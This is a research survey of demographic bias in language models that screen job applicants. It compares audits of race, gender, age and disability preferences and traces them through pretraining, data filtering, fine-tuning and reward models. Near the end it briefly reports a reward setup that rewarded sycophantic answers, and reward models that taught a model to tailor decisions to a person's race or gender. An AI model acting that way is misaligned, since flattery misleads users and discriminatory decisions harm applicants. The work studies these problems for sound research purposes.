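The racial result points in the same direction as the bias of human employers, but the gender result does not match recent field experiments, in which men have no general advantage. Developers train embedding models mainly for search, and these models only place texts closer together or further apart. Chat models give answers, and may have learned to avoid ones that look discriminatory. But the tasks also differ, so comparing these audits cannot show that training to be an assistant removed the preference for White names.

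### Occupations

Opposite preferences in different jobs can cancel out in an average. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024), Elass and three colleagues at Bocconi University registered a plan to have language models write CVs for men and women and then screen them. The results appeared as *Automating inequality?* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026.

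Six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). The researchers assigned the gender in each request at random and later removed direct references to gender from the résumés. A program could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time, so the models must have written differently about men and women. Models then scored the résumés and suggested salaries.

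Across all occupations, the average gap in scores between men and women was close to zero. But women scored lower than men in some mostly male occupations and higher in some mostly female ones. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, who was not one of the researchers, gives the figures in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). In the most segregated occupations, the difference in scores was about 2.7%. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. The average difference in suggested pay was 1.6%, within the range that Keita and colleagues found.

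Some of this may come from how the models wrote the résumés rather than how they judged them. If a model invents weaker experience for a woman, her résumé no longer describes an equally qualified applicant. The researchers designed the experiment to separate writing from assessment. When they supplied more specific details about education and experience, some of the differences in writing shrank, but differences in assessment remained. The results also varied between models, and between résumés that stated the applicant's gender and those that only implied it with a name.

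Carrasco Farré thinks earlier studies contradicted each other because the effects are opposite in different occupations. This could account for some of the conflict, such as the preference for women that Gaebler and colleagues found in school teaching, where 67% of their applicants were women. But it cannot account for the results of An and colleagues, whose models favoured women in male-dominated occupations as well. It also cannot explain why GPT-4o-mini preferred women for callbacks but gave men higher salaries, since both studies covered a range of jobs.

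Carrasco Farré also describes the models as a mirror of the labour market, and of these audits, this one comes closest to finding a human pattern across jobs. The pattern partly matches the field experiments that Schaerer and colleagues combined. Employers in those experiments still prefer women in female-dominated occupations, but they no longer prefer men in male-dominated ones, where the models still put women at a disadvantage. In male-dominated occupations, the models' choices resemble the existing workforce, or the employers of several decades ago, more than today's employers.

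## How much of the bias comes from human text, and from the choice of text?

Language models can learn from human text which groups people associate with which jobs, and some of their biases depend more on pretraining than on fine-tuning. Both findings support the view that models repeat what people would do. But text doesn't record how recruiters choose candidates, models can exaggerate what they learn from it, and developers decide which text to use.

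### Associations between words

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. If most training sentences that begin "The nurse finished" continue with "her shift", training makes "her" more probable than "his" after those words. After many similar sentences, the model associates nursing with women, even if no text states this as a rule. The model uses the same parameters for every task, so the association may also affect how it later judges a man who applies for a nursing job.

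Psychologists measure similar associations in people with the Implicit Association Test, in which participants pair words as quickly as they can. In one version, participants paired pleasant words with White names faster than with Black names. Researchers treat the difference in speed as a measure of how much more strongly people associate pleasant words with White names.

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) looked for the same associations in text using GloVe, a program much simpler than a language model. GloVe gives each word a list of 300 numbers based on which other words appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The version used was trained on about 840 billion words of web text.

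To imitate the psychological test, they calculated an association score for each name:

association = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers then subtracted the average score of the Black names from that of the White names and divided the result by the standard deviation across all the names. They repeated this with other sets of words:

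| Association | Effect in people | Effect in web text |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| White names pleasant, Black names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men's names with career, women's names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with science, female words with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

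Every human association that Caliskan and colleagues tested also appeared in the web text, in the same direction. The sizes in the two columns are not comparable, because one column gives differences in reaction time and the other gives differences between words.

They also tested the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment on employers. The White names were again closer to pleasant words, with an effect of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Across 50 occupations, the association between job titles and women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review, reports a weaker correlation of 0.50 in a similar study of Google News text.

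The names show an attitude, while the occupations mostly reflect who does which job. A model can learn both from text, and either can lead it to treat equally qualified applicants differently.

GloVe had no post-training, so these associations must come from the text and from how GloVe processes it. However, GloVe doesn't choose between applicants. An earlier version of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), assumed that closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an invitation to interview. That assumption works poorly for recent chat models. Web text associates White names with pleasant words, yet most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested slightly favoured Black names.

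### Swapping the fine-tuning data

If models learn their biases in pretraining, those biases should survive a change of fine-tuning data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this on 32 cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement. These included stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group, but most were other errors, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate.

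They used two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google. Developers had already fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which contains over 1,000 language tasks. The two fine-tuned models had opposite biases on some tests, including one for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

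The researchers then fine-tuned each base model on each collection three times, with different random settings, which produced twelve models. Each model answered pairs of questions that differed only in a detail that should not matter, and received a score from −1 to 1 for each bias. Models with the same fine-tuning data should have similar scores if biases come from fine-tuning, and models with the same base should if biases come from pretraining.

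The base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. The average distance between two models' scores was 12% larger if they had different bases than if they shared one. Different fine-tuning data increased the distance by 4%. On the tests where the original OLMo and T5 models had opposite biases, most models built on OLMo were biased in the same direction as the original OLMo model, and most built on T5 in the same direction as the original T5 model, whichever data they were fine-tuned on.

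The groups still overlapped heavily. On a standard measure of separation, where 1 means completely distinct groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping the models by base scored 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and grouping them at random scored 0.014. The researchers used a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that might change a model less than full fine-tuning does, but they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

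Fine-tuning also had more effect than these comparisons suggest. Before fine-tuning, both models scored close to zero on one form of belief bias. Afterwards, the original OLMo model scored −0.32 and the original T5 model scored 0.50. Pretraining seems to have determined the direction of the bias, but the bias only became visible after fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out.

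A bias can come from pretraining without being a copy of a human bias. OLMo and T5 both learned from text that people wrote, yet they have opposite biases, so human writing in general cannot explain the difference. The models learned from different selections of text, and they also differ in size and design. The experiment is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning creates most biases from nothing, but it doesn't show that models reproduce what people would do.

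### How models represent competence

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied how language models internally represent a person's expertise. They recorded the internal activity of three small models as the models read sentences by experts, such as someone who has studied a subject for years, and sentences by beginners. They used the average difference in activity between the two sets of sentences as a pattern representing expertise. Adding this pattern to a model's activity or subtracting it changed the model's decisions. Subtracting it from the activity of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, lowered the share of job applicants the model accepted from 78% to 53%.

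The researchers then gave the models 2,000 work questions from 20 occupations, each followed by a short description of the person asking. They measured how strongly the expertise pattern appeared when the description mentioned the person's race, gender, income or education. Instruction tuning, which is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, generally raised the expertise scores but mostly left the order of the groups unchanged. In Gemma-2-9B, however, the score for White people fell.

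This also suggests that pretraining has a lasting influence, but the groups were often not in the order that human prejudice would predict. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B gave high expertise scores to people who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or on a low income. The smaller Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black people higher scores than Hispanic and Asian people. Fuentes and Mueller also report that differences by race and gender were not significant, and an unchanged order is weak evidence of that influence if the groups hardly differ. All three models accepted applicants of each race and gender at similar rates, despite the differences in scores.

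### Men and women in the training text

If models copy text, their bias depends partly on how well the text represents people. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, could examine this because the Allen Institute for AI published Dolma, the text used to train OLMo-7B. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the job title.

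Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%. Women made up a smaller share of these occupations in Dolma than in American employment statistics, so a model that copied Dolma perfectly would still underrepresent them.

Thaler and colleagues then had OLMo-7B write over a million short texts about the same occupations, with prompts that didn't mention gender. They did the same with two post-trained versions. For each occupation, they measured how far the balance between men and women was from an even split. On this scale, 0 means equal numbers and 0.5 means that only one gender appears. The averages were:

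| Occupations | Dolma | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

An average of 0.25 corresponds to a 75% to 25% split, and 0.35 to an 85% to 15% split. The base model closely followed the gender pattern in its training text but made it more extreme.

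Part of this increase may come from the way the researchers counted. In the Dolma count, the sentence "She called the plumber" links plumbers with women, even though the plumber's gender is unknown. When a model writes about a plumber's typical day, most pronouns probably refer to the plumber. The researchers also discarded any generated text that mentioned both men and women, which could make the model look more one-sided. Dolma may therefore contain a stronger stereotype than the count suggests, and the model may have exaggerated it less than it appears.

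Post-training had a large effect here. After both stages, the average was the same as in Dolma, but the pattern was very different. The final model mentioned women more often than men in most occupations, and healthcare support went from nearly balanced to strongly one-sided.

Some of this may come from the fine-tuning data, which developers choose just as they choose the pretraining data. In the Tulu-2 data, 39% of the gendered words near job titles were female, and female words outnumbered male ones in a few traditionally male fields, such as installation and repair. In the preference data, the answers marked as better were more balanced than those marked as worse.

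Itzhak and colleagues also used Tulu-2 as one of the two collections in their experiment. Fine-tuning on it changed how OLMo-7B wrote about men and women, but the model's cognitive biases depended more on the base model than on the fine-tuning data. Some biases seem to survive fine-tuning better than others. Gender stereotypes may be easier to change because the example answers often mention men and women, while few are likely to deal with errors such as belief bias.

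All of this concerns how models describe workers, not how they choose between applicants. A model that usually writes about male engineers may still treat a woman's application fairly when it is given her qualifications.

### Age and experience

The gender balance of an occupation in text resembles the real one, but some widespread associations have much less basis in fact. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, yet women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Language models had learned the same association from text. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the more strongly a job or social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age (a correlation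 of 0.87).

Such a distortion can arise even if every picture is accurate. In photographs on the film website IMDb, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones, according to their real dates of birth. But celebrities are not typical workers. A model that learns from what people publish learns about the people others choose to write about and photograph.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT, using GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 résumés for applicants in 54 occupations, with men's and women's names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 years less relevant experience. When ChatGPT later scored the résumés, it generally rated older applicants higher, and age helped men more than women.

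These scores don't show how the model treats equally qualified men and women, because it had already given the women less experience. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, where each pair of candidates had the same work history, GPT-4o-mini was more likely to advance the woman. An association learned from text may matter more when a model has to fill in missing information than when the résumé supplies it.

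People make the same mistake about age. Guilbeault and colleagues asked 459 Americans to estimate the average age of workers in different occupations. Some participants had first searched for images of those occupations, while a control group had searched for unrelated things, such as apples. In the control group, participants who thought an occupation was mostly female guessed that its workers were about two years younger than did those who thought it was mostly male. The model's assumption is wrong about the workforce but close to what people believe, which fits the copying view.

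The difference was larger among participants who had searched for images of the occupations. People therefore seem to learn the association partly from online media, as models do. A recruiter and a model may share a bias because both learned it from the same source, even if the model's training data contained no record of how recruiters behave.

### Filtering the text

Developers, such as the Olmo team, filter the text that people publish. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of ten filters, points out that programs that select pages by language may not work reliably for all varieties of a language. Such a program could wrongly reject a page written in a dialect of English.

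Some developers also use a blocklist, which removes pages that contain certain words, usually obscenities or slurs. A blocklist ignores context, so it can remove medical advice, or a discussion by the people whom a slur targets, along with the abuse. Other filters judge the quality of a page in one of several ways:

- A small program learns to distinguish text that developers consider good from ordinary web pages, and then scores new pages.
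- A small language model trained on good text tries to predict each new page, and developers discard the pages that it predicts badly.
- A large language model reads a page and rates it, or rates examples from which a smaller program learns.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* gives CCNet, a filtered collection of web text, as an example of the prediction method. Its developers trained a small model on Wikipedia for each language and used it to calculate each page's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point. The filter keeps pages with low perplexity, which are written like Wikipedia, and can remove a sensible conversation because it is in slang.

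*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that quality filters are not neutral, because someone has to decide which text counts as good. Many developers choose Wikipedia, books and news, so the selected text leans towards the writing of wealthier and more educated groups. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, adds that a filter's quality ratings don't match other standards, such as whether a text is true or has won a Pulitzer Prize.

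Filtering the training text could reduce or increase a model's bias. Removing abusive pages may weaken hostile associations with a group, but removing informal writing or dialect may leave less text by the group's members and relatively more text about them by others. That imbalance could partly explain why some models suggest less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English, but there seems to be no direct test of this.

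Quality filters can't be responsible for every imbalance. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), the developers of Dolma didn't use a quality filter, so the shortage of women that Thaler and colleagues found in Dolma must have another cause. The shortage may already exist in what people publish, or it may come from the choice of websites and the other filters. Developers may rely less on filters in future, because experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggest that, with enough computing power, models perform best when trained on unfiltered text.

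No published study appears to have measured how filtering pretraining text changes a language model's hiring decisions. The closest evidence comes from models trained on captioned images. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which keeping only English captions made a model worse at tasks involving underrepresented socioeconomic groups but improved its scores on tests centred on Western countries. The study shows that filtering can affect groups differently, but its tests measured task performance rather than hiring decisions.

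A direct test would be to train the same model on filtered and unfiltered text, give both versions the same post-training, and compare how they treat matched applications. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different collections of text, but rejected the idea as too expensive. Developers such as the Olmo team train many small models to compare mixtures of text, and could also test those models for bias. Models that small may follow instructions too poorly to judge a résumé, but researchers could still measure which groups they associate with which jobs.

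## What does post-training do to the bias?

Some developers release both a base model and the finished assistant, so researchers can compare the two without training their own. Two teams did this in 2026, each with ten pairs of models. Wang and colleagues concluded that post-training greatly increases the influence of race, gender and disability on hiring. Bone and colleagues found no consistent change for race or gender, but found that bias against older applicants grew.

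### Choosing between two résumés

Wang and colleagues tested 20 post-trained models and 9 base models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, they created 100 candidates from official data on the skills, education and experience the job requires, and used GPT-4o to help write the résumés. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of man or woman, Black or White, and disabled or not disabled. They stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status in a section near the top.

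The models received a description of the job and two résumés from different candidates, and had to pick one by answering "1" or "2". Each model made 400 choices per occupation, or 70,800 in total. The two candidates differed in their qualifications and often in their identity too, so the researchers separated the effects with a logistic regression:

log(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = sum of (weight × difference between A and B)

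The sum covers gender, race, disability, education, experience, grades and skills. A weight of 0 means a characteristic makes no difference. A weight of 0.1 for women means the odds of choosing a woman over an equally qualified man are about 11% higher than even.

In the post-trained models, the odds were 13% higher for women (a weight of 0.119), 8% higher for Black candidates (0.079) and 6% lower for disabled candidates (−0.066). All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates. Disability raised the odds in some models and lowered them in others.

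To isolate the effect of post-training, the researchers compared ten of these models, from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, with their base versions. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

### Measuring bias in years of education

These percentages are large partly because the starting points are tiny. Given a man and a woman with the same qualifications, the base models would choose the woman 50.6% of the time, and the post-trained versions 53.2%. But the base models hardly respond to qualifications either. If one of two otherwise identical candidates had an extra year of work experience, the base models would choose that candidate 52.3% of the time, and the post-trained versions 59.9%.

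Comparing the weight of a candidate's identity with the weight of a qualification is more informative. Wang and colleagues do this for their 20 post-trained models, in which being a woman counts for about as much as one more year of education. They do not do it for the base models, so the last two columns below are this report's calculation from the weights they published for the ten pairs. Dividing the weight of being a woman by the weight of a year of education gives 0.0255 ÷ 0.0214 = 1.19 years before post-training and 0.1263 ÷ 0.0967 = 1.31 years afterwards.

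| Characteristic | Weight, base | Weight, post-trained | Growth | In years of education, base | In years of education, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.026 | +0.126 | 396% | +1.19 | +1.31 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 413% | +0.87 | +0.99 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% | −1.61 | −0.90 |
| One year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 352% | 1 | 1 |

On this measure, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew slightly, but well within the margin of error, and the disability penalty fell by almost half. The results depend on which qualification is used for comparison, because the weight given to education grew the most. Compared with experience, grades or skills, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by 16% to 53%, while the disability penalty still shrank by at least a quarter.

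Most of the reported growth in bias therefore occurs because the base models barely respond to anything in a résumé, and post-training made them respond to all of it, including the parts they should ignore.

The bias can still harm applicants, who face the larger version because employers use post-trained models. A model could give more weight to education without also giving more weight to race. But the base models were already biased in the same three directions, which weakens the claim that post-training created the bias. The results don't support the view that models copy people either, since employers in field experiments favour White applicants, while these base models slightly favoured Black applicants.

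### Changes that amplification cannot explain

The preference for women did not grow in proportion to the models' other preferences, as it should have if post-training only made models more responsive. The base models treated men and women alike in the occupations with the smallest share of women, where the weight for women was −0.002, and favored women in those with the largest share, where it was 0.052. Employers in recent field experiments show a similar pattern.

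After post-training, the weights were 0.109 and 0.146. Women now had an advantage even in the most male-dominated occupations, and the difference between the two kinds of occupation had not grown. This is the study's best evidence that post-training added a preference instead of strengthening an old one, but it is only suggestive because the base models' weights are imprecise. The advantage for women also began to increase with an occupation's pay.

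The post-trained models also weighted the same skills differently depending on who had them. For a White man without a disability, a one-standard-deviation increase in general skills added 0.19 to the log odds of selection. For a woman, a Black candidate or a disabled candidate, it added 0.12 to 0.14 more. Economists have found that people, too, sometimes take a good record as a sign of greater ability when it belongs to someone from a disadvantaged group.

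Résumés for candidates with no work experience also left out their general skills, so the models had less information about them. For these candidates, the disability penalty rose from 7% to 11% of the odds, and the advantage for women shrank but did not disappear. People also rely more on group stereotypes when they know little about an individual. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that models and people discriminate through similar mechanisms, even though the results differ.

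### The comparison with employers

To compare the models with people, Wang and colleagues averaged the results of the 20 post-trained models and set them beside the international field experiments that Lippens and colleagues combined:

| Group | Employers' positive replies | Post-trained models' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black compared with White candidates | 32% fewer | 9% more |
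| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The models' racial bias differs in direction from the employers', and their penalty for disability is far smaller. Both results count against the view that models repeat what people would do, although the size of the contrast depends on the choice of human baseline. The tasks also differed, because only the models faced a forced choice.

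A more serious problem is that the models were told a candidate was "Black or African American", while employers in the field experiments had to infer race from a name such as Lakisha. A direct statement leaves no doubt about race. It may also make the task look like a test for discrimination, and post-training teaches models not to discriminate. People might react similarly. The Australian public servants who saw candidates' identifying details on hypothetical applications also favoured women and ethnic minorities. Until researchers give these résumés to recruiters, they cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from stating race directly.

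### Disability in the training data

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the disability penalty in the examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully public training data. Of about 2.15 million examples, 110,295 concern safety. The researchers used GPT models to classify these and checked samples of the classifications by hand.

Disability appeared in 4.6% of the safety examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The difference was larger among examples about how people see or treat a group, where disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, it appeared 34% and 40% less often, respectively.

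The researchers also measured how a stated identity affected Olmo 3's internal activity. They changed one candidate's label, for example from White to Black, and calculated how far this pushed the model towards choosing that candidate. At the last layer, post-training increased the push towards women and Black candidates but slightly reduced it for disabled candidates.

Both findings fit the idea that models learned to favour the groups that their training examples defend most often. But three groups are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers did not train a model on more examples about disability to see whether the penalty disappeared. They also suggest a deeper reason for the penalty. A model may have learned the usual rule for race and gender, which is to ignore them, without learning that equal treatment of disabled people often requires an employer to make adjustments.

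### Names and graduation years

Bone and colleagues tested newer models from ten developers, all released in 2025 or later. Their prompts were much shorter. Each listed a vacancy and two applicants, gave each applicant's name, job title, degree, university, graduation year and a few skills, and asked the model to choose whom to interview. The researchers varied race and gender through the names that Kline, Rose and Walters used in their experiment on large companies. They varied age through the graduation year, which implied that the applicant was either at most 35 or at least 45. Each version of each model made 121,600 choices across 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree.

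On average, post-training moved the racial gap by 1.5 percentage points in favour of Black names and the gender gap by 1.1 points in favour of women. Nearly all of the racial shift came from two models, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4. Their base versions chose applicants with Black names 7.1 and 6.5 points less often than those with White names. After post-training, Gemma 3 chose applicants with Black names 0.2 points less often, and Granite 4 chose them 1.0 point more often. Without Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, the average gender shift falls to 0.5 points.

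The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 prefer White names, and the post-trained versions do not. These are the clearest examples of the pattern that Gao and colleagues suspected in their audit. However, the two base models responded very little to applicants' skills, so they may have picked the more familiar name rather than judged the applicants as a biased recruiter would.

Age was different, because the change appeared in most models. Post-training made eight of the ten more biased against older applicants, and the average penalty rose by 3.6 points, from about 2 to almost 6. Post-training also lowered older applicants' scores relative to younger ones when models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10 instead of making a forced choice, though by less than a tenth of a point.

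Here too, some of the change may come from base models that ignored most of the profile. Bone and colleagues publish a separate analysis of each model, which makes it possible to pick out the four whose base versions already responded most strongly to skills. Their results, rounded to whole percentage points, are:

| Model | Black names, before and after | Women, before and after | Over 40, before and after |
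|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | +3, 0 | +3, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Falcon H1 | 0, 0 | +6, +5 | −4, −2 |
| GLM 4 | +4, +3 | 0, 0 | −6, −13 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −1, +1 | 0, +2 | −3, −1 |

Post-training had no consistent effect on any of the three biases in these four models. The other six all became more biased against older applicants as they became better at matching skills to jobs. This suggests that much of the average change came from models that started to respond to the profile as a whole. In GLM 4, however, the age penalty more than doubled while the response to skills grew by only about a third, so post-training probably did strengthen the bias itself.

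### Applicants whom almost every model rejects

Bone and colleagues also studied whether the models rejected the same people. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. About 1% of applicants would be excluded if the models' preferences had nothing in common. If the models agreed perfectly, about half would be, because each contest has a loser.

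The rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. Most of this increase came from greater agreement about qualifications. The average correlation between two models' choices, excluding the effects of identity, rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their biases rose by only 0.09.

Every group had the same profiles, so agreement about qualifications cannot explain why some groups fared worse than others. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the share of applicants whom nearly all the models rejected ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% for the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% for the post-trained ones. Age made the largest difference. For the post-trained models, the share was 20.1% among older applicants and 14.5% among younger ones.

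This result shows that post-training by separate developers made their models more alike, in their biases as well as in their judgement of skills. Bone and colleagues think shared training data may be one reason, since developers often use the same public collections. The rates do not predict how many people would fail to find work, because each applicant faced a single opponent and all ten models judged the same contest, while a real applicant competes for many jobs against different people.

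### Why the two studies differ

Part of the disagreement disappears when both sets of results are put in the same units. In a contest between two equally qualified candidates, the 413% increase that Wang and colleagues report for race is a shift of about 1.9 percentage points, and Bone and colleagues found a shift of 1.5 points. For gender, the shifts are about 2.5 points for Wang and colleagues and 1.1 points for Bone and colleagues.

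The two studies also tested mostly different models. Only the Qwen and Olmo families appear in both, and the Qwen versions differ. Most of the racial shift in one study came from two outliers, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, which the other study didn't test. Neither study tested both age and disability, so we can't tell whether the two penalties have the same cause.

The effect of post-training probably depends most on how the prompt indicates a candidate's identity. The best comparison is the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which both Wang and colleagues and Bone and colleagues examined. When Wang and colleagues stated the candidates' race, post-training pushed the model's internal activity towards choosing Black candidates. When Bone and colleagues used names instead, the base model favoured Black applicants by 2 points and the post-trained model did not favour them. Post-training may have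 taught Olmo 3 to react to explicit mentions of race without changing its reaction to names in the same way.

The results with names are more relevant to whether models copy recruiters, because employers usually see a name and not a declaration of race. The results with stated identities are more useful for studying what post-training teaches a model about social groups. Testing the same ten pairs with both kinds of cue would show how much of the difference comes from the cue.

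### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Olmo developers published a version of the model after each stage of post-training, and Bone and colleagues repeated their hiring test on these versions. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested a smaller Olmo 3 model by asking it for short stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the worker's gender. Another model then identified the worker's gender in each story.

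The table gives the odds that the worker in a story is a woman, relative to the base model, and the gaps in the hiring test in percentage points:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Odds of a female character | Hiring: women | Hiring: Black names | Hiring: over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | +2.6 | +2.0 | −5.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | +2.6 | −0.4 | −10.1 |
| After preference training | 2.77 | +2.3 | −0.2 | −9.4 |
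| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | +2.4 | −0.1 | −9.3 |

Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. That stage removed the preference for Black names and doubled the age penalty, and the later stages made little difference to either. In the stories, the odds of a female character kept rising in the later stages, but by amounts that are small compared with their margins of error.

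These odds mean that if the base model made half of the characters in an occupation women, about 70% would be women after supervised fine-tuning and about 76% in the finished model. Post-training raised the share of women across occupations but did not erase occupational stereotypes. The order of occupations stayed much the same, with secretaries and nurses still the most likely to be women and carpenters and mechanics the least. The earlier Olmo model that Thaler and colleagues tested also wrote about women more often after post-training.

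Gadhia and colleagues looked for an explanation in the fine-tuning data. Words such as "she" and "mother" occurred 7.7% more often than their male counterparts, about 2.41 million times against 2.24 million. That surplus is too small to explain why the odds more than doubled. Most mentions of the occupations referred to men, which would favor a shift in the opposite direction.

The cause may be a small part of the data that doesn't stand out in these counts. If the language models that wrote many of the example answers tend to make fictional workers women, Olmo 3 could learn to do the same from relatively few stories. Some of the measured change may also come from the prompts. Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model the opening of a story to continue but gave the later versions an instruction, so the base model and the next version differ in prompt wording as well as training.

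The hiring results suggest that a model's descriptions of workers are a poor guide to its hiring decisions. Post-training roughly tripled the odds that Olmo 3 would imagine a worker as a woman, but it barely changed the model's preference for hiring women. The two studies used Olmo models of different sizes, which might explain some of the difference. Still, how a model pictures a typical worker and how it chooses between two actual applicants seem to be separate habits, and post-training can change one without changing the other.

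Olmo 3 also provides evidence both for and against the idea that post-training amplifies what the base model learned. From the base model to the finished one, the age penalty grew by 82% and the response to matching skills by 83%. But the preference for women did not grow, and the preference for Black names disappeared.

### Did developers intend the shift?

Many post-trained models favour women and Black applicants, at least slightly. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had a language model read a sample of applications and suggest characteristics that might affect a decision, rather than starting from a fixed list of groups. They then varied one characteristic at a time and looked for those that affected the tested model's choice but that it did not give as a reason. In hiring, every such effect of race or gender favoured Black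 applicants or women, by about 3 to 5 percentage points.

The seven models included Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, a company that has promoted Grok as an alternative to politically progressive chatbots. Grok favoured applicants with Black-sounding names by about 3 points. A shared cause, such as similar training data or methods, therefore seems more likely than a deliberate choice by companies with progressive aims. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that post-training may have overcorrected an earlier bias, but they did not test this.

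Developers say they want equal treatment, judging by one published example. Anthropic has released a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to turn this constitution into 329 criteria for scoring answers. One criterion measures whether a model treats comparable people differently because of their demographic group. It does not record which group benefits, so training a model to do well on it would discourage a preference for women as much as a preference for men. The criteria are the researchers' interpretation of the constitution and do not show how Anthropic trains Claude.

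Training can also fail to achieve its stated aim. The same constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. But when the researchers had Google's Gemma 3 rank answers according to the constitution, the scoring system they derived from its rankings rewarded sycophantic answers.

Biased preference data can have a similar effect. Gaebler and colleagues took a task in which a model recommends one of two jobs to a person, and changed the preference labels to favour stereotypical answers, such as a mostly female occupation for a woman. They then used these labels to train a reward model, a program that learns from people's or other models' choices between answers and then scores new answers during training. Language models trained with its scores gave more stereotypical recommendations for both jobs and films. Preferences in the data can therefore spread to subjects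 the data never covered. But the researchers added this bias on purpose, so the experiment does not show which biases ordinary preference data contains.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), by Demir, Shen and other researchers at Meta, found that bias can grow during post-training even when nobody adds it. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen base model on 10,000 conversations that didn't refer to people. They then used reinforcement learning to make its answers more helpful, with prompts in which a person's race or gender was irrelevant to the request. The answers improved, but the model's yes-or-no decisions about people came to depend more on race and gender.

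Part of the explanation is the reward model, a widely available one called Skywork. Demir and colleagues gave it pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender mentioned, each with the same answer. Skywork scored the White version higher in 69% of comparisons and the male version higher in 74%. This is the opposite of the usual tilt in hiring, which might suggest that reward models cannot be the cause of that tilt.

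However, a constant bonus for White or male prompts has no effect on this kind of training. The algorithm only compares answers to the same prompt, so a bonus that all of them receive cancels out. Skywork also scored an answer higher when it was paired with the version of the prompt for which the model had written it. This effect is smaller but does not cancel out, so training rewarded the model for adapting its answers to the person's race or gender, whichever group the person belonged to. The researchers tried four corrections, and each slowed the growth of the bias without preventing it.

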